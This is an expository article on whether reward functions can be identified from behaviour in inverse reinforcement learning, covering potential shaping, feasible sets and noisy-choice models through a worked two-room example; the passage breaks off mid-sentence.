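# Identifiability of reward functions from behavior

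## What does it mean to identify a reward from behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its actions. An observer watches a driver, a mouse in a maze or a robot, and looks for a reward function that would explain its choices. A reward function is a rule that assigns numerical scores, and it explains the choices if the agent seems to be trying to get the highest total score it can. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward function and produces behavior. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and to estimate what people want.

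A reward function is identifiable if an observer with unlimited data could recover it. Usually many reward functions lead to the same behavior, so the observer can only narrow the possibilities to a class of equivalent rewards. The reward is then identifiable up to that class. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of identifiability to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control policies. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

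### The formal setting

Most of the theory models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. The transition law gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. The reward may depend on the state and action, $r(s,a)$, or also on the next state, $R(s,a,s')$. Averaging $R$ over next states always gives a reward of the first kind, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two are equivalent only under the transition law used for the averaging.

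Five further quantities come up throughout.

- A policy is the agent's way of behaving: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of events: $G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$.
- The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy: $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G\mid s_0=s]$.
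- The Q-function is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy from then on: $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$.
- The advantage of an action is the difference between the two: $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$.

In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest achievable expected return. We write $V$, $Q$ and $A$ without a superscript when they refer to an optimal policy. The advantage $A$ is then zero for the best actions and negative for all others, and its size is the expected return lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

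### Two rooms

A small example illustrates these definitions. An agent lives in a building with two rooms, 0 and 1. Its two actions are *stay*, which keeps it in the same room, and *switch*, which moves it to the other room. Both always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in room 1 and nothing for each step it begins in room 0, whichever action it takes.

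The best plan is to get to room 1 and remain there. Starting in room 1, the agent collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)$, so $V(1)=10$. Starting in room 0, it earns nothing on the first step and is in room 1 on the next, so $V(0)=0+0.9\times 10=9$. Now suppose it makes one mistake. Switching out of room 1 gives $Q(1,\textit{switch})=1+0.9\times 9=9.1$, which is 0.9 below the value of the room. Staying in room 0 gives $Q(0,\textit{stay})=0+0.9\times 9=8.1$, again 0.9 below. The wrong action therefore has an advantage of −0.9 in either room. (The two costs agree because both mistakes have the same effect: the agent begins its next step in a room worth 9 instead of one worth 10, and the discount turns that difference of 1 into 0.9.)

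### Why the problem has no unique answer

Now consider an observer who knows the rooms, the actions and the discount factor, but not the reward. The observer sees that the agent switches in room 0 and stays in room 1. Which rewards would make this behavior optimal?

A constant reward is consistent with any observed policy, because if every step gives the same reward, every course of events has the same return and all policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with recognizing, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single solution. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, so the learner needs a further rule to choose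 from it, a difficulty they called "degeneracy".

For rewards that depend on the state alone, their result is a short list of inequalities. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_{\pi}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $P_{\pi}$ is the same table for the policy's own choices, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R$ lists the state values under the policy, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. In the two rooms, it reduces to $V^{\pi}(1)\ge V^{\pi}(0)$, which simplifies to $R(1)\ge R(0)$. Any pair of rewards that satisfies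 this inequality is consistent with the policy. Knowing the policy perfectly therefore rules out half of the plane of possible reward pairs, and the constant rewards lie along the edge of the remaining half.

Once the reward may also depend on the action, there is still more freedom. Take any policy that assigns one action to each state, pay 1 whenever the agent takes that action, and pay nothing otherwise. The policy then earns the maximum at every step, so it must be optimal. This recipe rationalizes any such behavior in any environment. (Cao and colleagues give a looser version in which the payments can be any positive numbers. Read literally, that goes too far: if switching in room 0 paid 100 and staying in room 1 paid 0.01, the agent would do better to leave room 1 again and again.)

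Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Amin and Singh treat two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, and show that multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, gives an equivalent reward. For example, state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from each value in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second. A constant reward is harder to identify, because an agent that cares about nothing may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. A learning method that always recognized indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have goals, so Amin and Singh do not require the learner to recognize it.

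### Why not be content with the policy?

For some purposes, an observer can use the observed policy without identifying the reward, which is hard to determine. Skalse and Abate note, for example, that someone who uses inverse reinforcement learning only to imitate a demonstrator has no fundamental need for the inferred preferences to be the true ones.

Cao and colleagues use the Lucas critique to explain why identifying the reward matters when conditions change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about using statistical models to evaluate government policy. Such models record the decision rules that people follow under existing regulations. People chose those rules because they were optimal under those regulations, so they will choose different ones when the regulations change, and a forecast based on the old rules will fail. A forecaster who knows what people are trying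 to achieve can instead work out their new best response. Cao and colleagues argue that this requires the specific reward that the agents face, not just any reward that fits their observed behavior.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a related reason to learn rewards: a slight change in the environment, such as a different noise level in the transition law, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still transfers. The agent's actual reward does transfer, but a reward that a learner has picked from the many that fit the behavior may not, as the two rooms show.

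Suppose the dynamics change so that *stay* moves the agent to the other room and *switch* keeps it in place. The table compares five rewards before and after the change. The "room reward" is the one defined above, the "move reward" is given for the observed action in each room, and the "stay reward" is given for staying in either room.

| Reward | Pay in room 0 (stay, switch) | Pay in room 1 (stay, switch) | Best actions, original building | Best actions, rewired building |
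| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room reward | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | switch in 0, stay in 1 | stay in 0, switch in 1 |
| Doubled room reward | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | switch in 0, stay in 1 | stay in 0, switch in 1 |
| Move reward | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | switch in 0, stay in 1 | switch in 0, stay in 1 |
| Stay reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | stay in both | stay in both |
| Constant reward | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | any | any |

In the original building, an agent with the room reward and an agent with the move reward always behave identically. In the rewired building, they choose opposite actions in both rooms, and the agent with the move reward settles in room 0. An observer who had inferred the move reward from an agent that was actually rewarded for being in room 1 would mispredict all of its choices in the rewired building.

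### Ambiguity and tolerance

Confusing the room reward with its double is harmless in both buildings, and confusing it with the move reward causes harm only in the rewired one. Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) develops this idea into a general framework.

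Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see, given unlimited data, if that reward were the true one. The output might be a policy, a probability distribution over courses of events, or a ranking of them. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees $f(R^*)$, and a sensible learning method ends up with some reward $R'$ for which $f(R')=f(R^*)$. The function $f$ sorts all reward functions into groups, with two rewards in the same group exactly when they produce the same output. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the invariance partition of $f$. Even unlimited data from this source cannot determine which reward in the group containing $R^*$ is the true one.

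An application has a partition too. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns what the user wants to compute from it, for instance an optimal policy in some building. Two rewards in the same group of $g$ give the user the same result, so the user can exchange one for the other. These groups describe the application's tolerance. The ambiguity of the data source is harmless for the application exactly when, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

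$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The partition of rewards induced by $f$ must refine the one induced by $g$, meaning that any rewards the observer cannot separate are ones the user does not need to separate. "Harmless" here means a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is. Without refinement, a learner may still find a suitable reward, but through luck or a built-in preference among rewards rather than because of the data.

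Let $f$ return the best actions in the original building. Of the five rewards in the table, $f$ groups the room reward, its double and the move reward together, and puts the stay reward and the constant reward in separate groups. If the user wants to act well in the same building, $g$ is the same function as $f$, so the condition holds trivially. If the user wants to act well in the rewired building, $g$ separates the room reward from the move reward but $f$ does not, so the condition fails no matter how much we observe the original building.

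Whether an observer can rule out the constant reward depends on how an indifferent agent breaks ties. The constant reward has its own group here because Skalse and colleagues, in their result on optimal behavior, assume a policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability. An indifferent agent therefore sometimes stays in room 0, and a patient observer notices. Amin and Singh let an indifferent agent do anything, including act exactly like an agent that wants to be in room 1, so no observer can ever rule out the constant reward. Their assumption is more cautious, since real agents that are indifferent between two actions may well settle into a habit.

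The same framework ranks data sources by ambiguity. If one can compute $g(R)$ from $f(R)$ alone, then $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$, because processing an observation cannot restore a lost distinction. For example, the Q-function distinguishes the room reward (best value 10) from its double (best value 20), but the optimal policy, which one can compute from the Q-function, is the same for both. Watching a single agent that starts in room 1 reveals even less, because the agent stays there forever and the observer cannot even rule out the stay reward.

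### Too little data, the wrong model, and non-identifiability

An inferred reward can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to identifiability, and these need different remedies. The simplest reason is too little data. An observer who has seen three steps, all in room 1, cannot tell what the agent would do in room 0. More data helps, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, if every state keeps recurring, the fraction of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the policy's true probability of that action. They therefore treat estimating the policy as separate from the inverse problem, which is to infer the reward from a known policy. Skalse and colleagues also study the limit of infinite data, and leave open how much information a dataset of a given size contains.

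A wrong model of the agent is more dangerous, because extra data do not reliably expose it. Suppose the agent wants to be in room 1 but believes the door of room 0 is locked, so it stays in whichever room it starts in. An observer who assumes the agent knows the building will find that the stay reward fits perfectly, and will grow more confident in it with each further day of watching. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that the learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs and constraints when the model omits part of the agent's situation. Some misspecification is unavoidable with people. For example, most methods assume that the agent discounts the future by a fixed factor per step, but much behavioral research suggests that people do not. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about the discount factor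 or the transition law can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Non-identifiability remains even with unlimited data and exactly the right model. The observer still cannot choose between the room reward and the move reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them. The observer has to bring in a different kind of evidence, add an assumption that selects one of these rewards (a normalization), or use the learned reward only in applications where the ambiguity does not matter.

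The size of the class depends on the kind of agent. In the original building, a wrong action loses the agent 0.9 under the room reward, 1.8 under its double and 1 under the move reward. An optimal agent never takes a wrong action, so the observer can't learn the size of the loss from its behavior. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them less often when the loss is larger, gives the observer some evidence about that size.

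## Which changes to a reward leave optimal behavior unchanged?

An observer who sees only optimal choices cannot distinguish two rewards that make the same actions optimal in every state. The simplest change to a reward that keeps the optimal actions the same is positive scaling, as in the doubled room reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy remains the best. Other changes are less obvious, and some preserve the optimal actions only in one particular environment.

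### Potential shaping

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to guide a learning agent towards its goal, but a careless bonus can change which behavior is best. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the two-room example to find room 1 quickly, and adds a bonus of 9 for each move from room 0 to room 1. An agent that stays in room 1 has a return of 10, but one that keeps leaving and coming back collects the bonus every second step and has a return of about 48.

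Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition behind the remedy, for the case without discounting: the bonuses around any closed loop should add up to zero. A designer can ensure this by assigning a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and then paying the agent for increases in potential and charging it for decreases. With discounting, the shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

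Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change preserves the optimal policies for any potential and any transition law. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Over the first $T$ steps, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs. If $\Phi$ is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The return therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the agent's actions.

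The same calculation works from any state and first action, so for every policy $\pi$

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V'^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad A'^{\pi}(s,a)=A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount, which preserves their ranking and the gaps between them. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal under shaping, because every policy falls short of the best one by as much as before. The notes credit Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975.

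In the two rooms, let $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=10$.

| Action | Room reward | Added term | Shaped reward | Q under shaped reward | Advantage under either reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Switch out of room 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch out of room 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

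Unlike the room reward, the shaped reward gives nothing for being in room 1. It also makes room 0 more valuable than room 1 (9 against 0), because an agent in room 0 can still collect a reward of 9. Yet every advantage is the same under both rewards. If we choose the original value function as the potential, so that $\Phi(0)=9$ and $\Phi(1)=10$, the shaped reward equals the advantage function, which is 0 for each correct action and −0.9 for each mistake.

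Adding a constant $c$ to every step is also potential shaping, with $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

The proof works only if $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero, which may not happen if the process stops. Suppose the agent starts in room 0 and acts only once. Under the room reward, both actions earn 0, so they are equally good, but the shaped reward gives 9 for switching. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the potential to be zero in every terminal state. The term might also fail to go to zero in an environment with infinitely many states, because the potential might grow without limit. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the theorem to such environments under additional conditions on the potential.

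### In what sense is shaping necessary?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only additive term that preserves the optimal policies for every transition law and every original reward. If a term $F(s,a,s')$ is not potential shaping, then adding it changes the optimal policies for some transition law and some reward. It may still leave them unchanged in a particular environment.

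Part of the reason is easy to see. Fix one transition law, and suppose that adding $F$ preserves the optimal policies of every reward. It must then preserve those of the zero reward, for which all policies are optimal, so all policies are optimal under $F$ alone. Let $U(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under $F$. Since no action is better than any other, $U(s)=\mathbb{E}[F(s,a,S')+\gamma U(S')]$ for every action $a$, where $S'$ is the random next state. Setting $\Phi=-U$ gives

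$$\mathbb{E}[F(s,a,S')]=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s),$$

so $F$ agrees with potential shaping on average over the next states. To show that it agrees for each separate next state, one has to vary the transition law.

Positive scaling does not contradict the converse, because the term it adds does not preserve optimal behavior for every reward. Doubling the room reward adds the room reward to itself, which leaves optimal behavior unchanged. But if the agent originally loses 1 for each step in room 1, adding the room reward cancels that loss and makes all policies optimal.

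The 1999 proof allows any action to lead from any state to any other, but a designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible. For example, the designer of a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot jump to a distant square. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds when the designer has this kind of knowledge, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions can lead to them.

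Their proof compares shaping to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. Shaping must add the same total to any two trajectories with the same start, end and length. In the two rooms, staying in room 1 for two steps adds $-1+0.9\times(-1)=-1.9$, and a round trip through room 0 adds $-10+0.9\times 9=-1.9$. The careless bonus fails this test because it adds nothing for staying and 8.1 for the round trip.

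### Successor-state redistribution

An agent chooses an action but not which of the action's possible outcomes occurs. Only the average payment over these outcomes affects its expected return. Successor-state redistribution is any change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ that preserves this average for each state and action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')]=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')].$$

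If the door of room 0 jams half the time, a reward of 1 for every attempt to switch has the same average as a reward of 2 when the door opens and 0 when it jams. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens, because such a transition has no weight in the average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even the complete Q-function determines the reward only up to redistribution among outcomes, which preserves the average reward for each state and action. We can compute the value of each state from the Q-function, then subtract the expected discounted value of the next state from $Q(s,a)$ to get the average immediate reward. The Q-function doesn't determine how the reward varies across outcomes around that average. If the reward has the form $r(s,a)$, it is the same for every outcome, so the Q-function determines it uniquely.

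### All rewards with the same optimal actions

Scaling, shaping and redistribution all preserve the relative severity of different mistakes. Under the room reward, the wrong action is equally bad in room 0 and room 1, and no combination of the three changes can make one mistake a hundred times worse than the other. An optimal agent makes neither mistake, so their relative severity doesn't affect its behavior. The class of rewards with the same optimal actions in a single environment must therefore be larger than the class these three changes can produce.

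Skalse and colleagues describe the whole class. A reward $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ of states such that, for all states and actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. They prove that an optimal policy that uses every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward up to these transformations and no further.

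Maximizing the left-hand side of the condition over actions gives $\Psi(s)=\max_a\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')]$, which is the Bellman optimality equation for $R_2$. Its only solution is the optimal value function, so $\Psi$ must be the optimal value function for $R_2$, and the actions that attain equality are the optimal actions for $R_2$. Conversely, if $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$, the optimal value function for $R_2$ can serve as $\Psi$.

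This gives a recipe for constructing every reward in the class. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ as the value of each state. Then choose a loss $c(s,a)$ for each action, which must be zero if the action is optimal and positive otherwise, and set

$$r_2(s,a)=\Psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(S')]-c(s,a).$$

In the two rooms, let us make room 0 worth 50 and room 1 worth −20, with a loss of 1 for staying in room 0 and a loss of 100 for switching out of room 1. The recipe gives these payments:

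- switching out of room 0: $50-0.9\times(-20)=68$;
- staying in room 0: $50-0.9\times 50-1=4$;
- staying in room 1: $-20-0.9\times(-20)=-2$;
- switching out of room 1: $-20-0.9\times 50-100=-165$.

The agent now receives a reward of −2 on every step it spends in room 1. It still moves there and never leaves, because it receives 68 for leaving room 0 and would receive −165 for returning. An observer cannot distinguish it from the agent that is rewarded for being in room 1.

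*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar decomposition for problems with a fixed number of steps. One term is a penalty on actions the expert never takes, and the other amounts to shaping by the value function.

### The feasible set is a cone

The feasible set contains all rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. It is slightly larger than the class above because it also includes rewards that make other actions equally good, such as constant rewards.

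For rewards that depend on the state alone, the feasible set is the set of solutions to Ng and Russell's matrix inequality from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the inequality from the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when its action maximizes $R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^{\pi}(s')$ in every state. All actions in a state receive the same $R(s)$, so they can differ only in the expected value of the next state. In matrix form, the policy is therefore optimal exactly when $P_{\pi}V^{\pi}\ge P_aV^{\pi}$ for every action $a$. The values satisfy $V^{\pi}=R+\gamma P_{\pi}V^{\pi}$, so $V^{\pi}=(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}R$, where the inverse exists because $\gamma<1$. Substituting this into the comparison gives Ng and Russell's inequality.

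In the two rooms, the policy always leads to room 1, so

$$P_{\pi}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-0.9P_{\pi})^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The values are $V^{\pi}(0)=R(0)+9R(1)$ and $V^{\pi}(1)=10R(1)$. They differ by exactly $R(1)-R(0)$, which is why the inequality reduces to $R(1)\ge R(0)$.

Rewards that also depend on the action need two inequalities, one for each possible mistake:

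$$r(0,\textit{switch})+9\,r(1,\textit{stay})\ \ge\ 10\,r(0,\textit{stay}),$$
$$1.9\,r(1,\textit{stay})\ \ge\ r(1,\textit{switch})+0.9\,r(0,\textit{switch}).$$

The upper inequality requires moving to room 1 for good to yield at least as much reward as staying in room 0 for good. The lower one requires two steps in room 1 to yield at least as much as a round trip to room 0.

These inequalities are all linear and have no constant term, so multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward. The feasible rewards therefore form a convex cone. In the four-dimensional space of rewards $r(s,a)$, the cone for the two rooms contains a plane of rewards that consist of shaping alone, on which both inequalities hold with equality. The cone extends from this plane in two further directions, which correspond to the losses from the two mistakes.

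*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set through occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure $d$ lists the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Its expected return is proportional to $r^{\top}d$, the sum of all rewards weighted by these shares. The demonstrator, with occupancy measure $d_e$, is therefore optimal exactly when

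$$r^{\top}(d_e-d)\ge 0\quad\text{for every achievable } d.$$

The achievable measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the rewards that satisfy the condition form its normal cone at $d_e$. The paper considers only non-negative rewards that sum to 1, which removes the freedom to rescale but still leaves many candidates, including a constant reward.

### Seeing trajectories instead of the whole policy

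So far the observer has known what the agent would do in every state. An observer who only watches an optimal agent learns the policy in the states that the agent visits. If the agent starts in room 0, it soon passes through both rooms and reveals everything. If it starts in room 1, it never leaves, and the observer has to compare staying there with plans that the agent never carries out. Two inequalities remain:

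$$10\,r(1,\textit{stay})\ge r(1,\textit{switch})+9\,r(0,\textit{stay}),$$
$$1.9\,r(1,\textit{stay})\ge r(1,\textit{switch})+0.9\,r(0,\textit{switch}).$$

The round-trip condition is unchanged, but the agent no longer has to prefer leaving room 0 to staying there. The observer can only infer that moving permanently to room 0 is not worth the trip. The feasible set is still a cone, but it is larger and includes the stay reward.

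Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The reward must make the observed actions optimal in the visited states, but any set of actions may be optimal in the other states. Rewards in unvisited states can therefore vary widely, though if they are high enough to make going there worthwhile, the rewards for leaving the visited states may have to be lower to compensate. For example, staying in room 0 could give a reward of 1,000 per step, as long as leaving room 1 carries a penalty of 9,000. With this reward, an agent that starts in room 1 stays there, as it does under the room reward, but one that starts in room 0 never leaves.

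### One environment or all of them

These reward changes differ in whether they still preserve optimal behavior when the environment changes. In the table, "safe" means that the reward change leaves the optimal policies in the new environment the same, whatever the original reward was.

| Change to the reward | New transition law | New discount factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive scaling | Safe | Safe |
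| Adding a constant | Safe | Safe |
| Potential shaping | Safe | Can fail |
| Successor-state redistribution | Can fail | Safe |
| Other optimality-preserving transformations | Can fail | Can fail |

Potential shaping is sure to preserve optimal behavior under a new transition law only if the shaping term depends on the actual next state. In the rewired building, *switch* keeps the agent in place and *stay* moves it. The shaped reward gives 9 for switching out of room 0. If the 9 is given for the transition from room 0 to room 1, the agent still goes to room 1 and remains there. If it is given for the action *switch* in room 0, the agent can collect 9 on every step without moving, so it remains in room 0. The two versions agree on every transition that can occur in the original building, so they differ only by successor-state redistribution.

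The same distinction explains the effect of the move reward, which rewards the agent for taking the observed action in each room. In the original building, it equals the room reward multiplied by 10/9 and shaped with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=10/9$. Both changes preserve optimal behavior under any transition law. The move reward leads the agent to the wrong room after the rewiring only because it also differs from the scaled and shaped room reward on transitions that were previously impossible.

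Potential shaping can change optimal behavior if the agent's discount factor differs from the one used in the shaping, because the added terms contain $\gamma$. Suppose $\Phi(0)=10$, $\Phi(1)=0$ and the shaping uses a discount factor of 0.9. The shaped reward is then 10 for switching out of room 1, 1 for staying there, −1 for staying in room 0 and −10 for switching out of it. An agent that also discounts by 0.9 stays in room 1. An agent that discounts by 0.5 gets a return of 2 from staying in room 1, but $10+0.5\times(-2)=9$ from switching to room 0 and remaining there, so it switches. Under the unshaped room reward, both agents would stay in room 1.

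For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that positive scaling and adding a constant are the only changes that leave optimal behavior unchanged in every environment. Optimal behavior across all environments can therefore distinguish rewards that behavior in a single environment cannot. Suppose three rooms give rewards of either (0, 0.2, 1) or (0, 0.8, 1) per step, and the agent can walk from any room to any other. Under both rewards, it goes to the third room and stays there. Suppose instead that the agent must choose between staying in the middle room forever and a fair coin toss that places it in one of the other two forever. The coin toss gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, so the agent chooses it under (0, 0.2, 1) and the middle room under (0, 0.8, 1).

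## What does noisy behavior reveal about the reward?

If an agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, an observer who knows how a mistake's frequency depends on the lost reward can infer the lost reward from the frequency.

### Two models of noisy choice

A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability that depends exponentially on its advantage:

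$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta A(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta A(s,a'))}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent favors better actions. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its policy approaches an optimal one. In the two rooms, where the wrong action is worth 0.9 less than the right one, an agent with $\beta=1$ takes the right action with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.9})=0.711$.

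A maximum-causal-entropy policy is random because the agent earns a bonus for randomness. Entropy, written $\mathcal{H}$, measures this randomness. It is the average value of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the agent's choices in state $s$, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=1/\beta.$$

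The solution resembles the Boltzmann formula, but with "soft" values that include the future bonuses:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(S')]$.

A Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it would behave optimally afterwards, although it won't, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy agent takes its later randomness into account. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, then takes one final action behind the door it chose. Behind the left door, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Behind the right door, both actions give 0.9. With $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the Boltzmann-rational agent prefers the left door (probability 0.522) because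 the largest reward is there. The maximum-causal-entropy agent prefers the right door (probability 0.563) because acting randomly there loses no reward.

The models happen to give the same result in the two rooms because the bonus is worth the same in both. It raises the values from 9 and 10 to 12.41 and 13.41, so the difference stays at 1.

### From frequencies to losses

Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

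$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\beta\,\big[A(s,a)-A(s,a')\big].$$

An observer who counts the agent's choices in a room and finds frequencies of 0.711 and 0.289 can compute $\log(0.711/0.289)=0.9$, which is how much better the more frequent action is than the other. Noisy choices therefore provide cardinal information, whereas an optimal agent's choices provide only the ordinal information of which action is better.

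| Reward | Loss from the wrong action | Right action, optimal agent | Right action, $\beta=1$ | Right action, $\beta=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room reward | 0.9 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.858 |
| Shaped room reward | 0.9 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.858 |
| Move reward | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Doubled room reward | 1.8 | 1 | 0.858 | 0.973 |
| Constant reward | 0 | anything | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noisy behavior rules out the constant reward, because an agent with that reward would choose each action half the time. It also distinguishes the room reward from the move reward, but the difference in behavior is small, and an observer would need about 2,000 choices before it exceeded two standard errors. The original and shaped room rewards remain indistinguishable because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

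An observer must know $\beta$ to tell the room reward from its double. An agent that takes the right action with probability 0.858 could have the doubled reward and $\beta=1$, or the room reward and $\beta=2$. The choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so doubling one and halving the other leaves them unchanged. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ also can't tell the room reward from the move reward, since the move reward with $\beta=0.9$ gives the same probability, 0.711, as the room reward with $\beta=1$.

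Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same by expected return exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. These are also the changes that an observer of noisy behavior cannot detect when $\beta$ is unknown. Such an observer can therefore work out how any two policies compare in this environment, including policies the agent never follows, whereas an observer of optimal behavior learns only which policies are best.

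### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit a given maximum-causal-entropy policy, if the observer knows $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition law. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward produces the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its soft value function:

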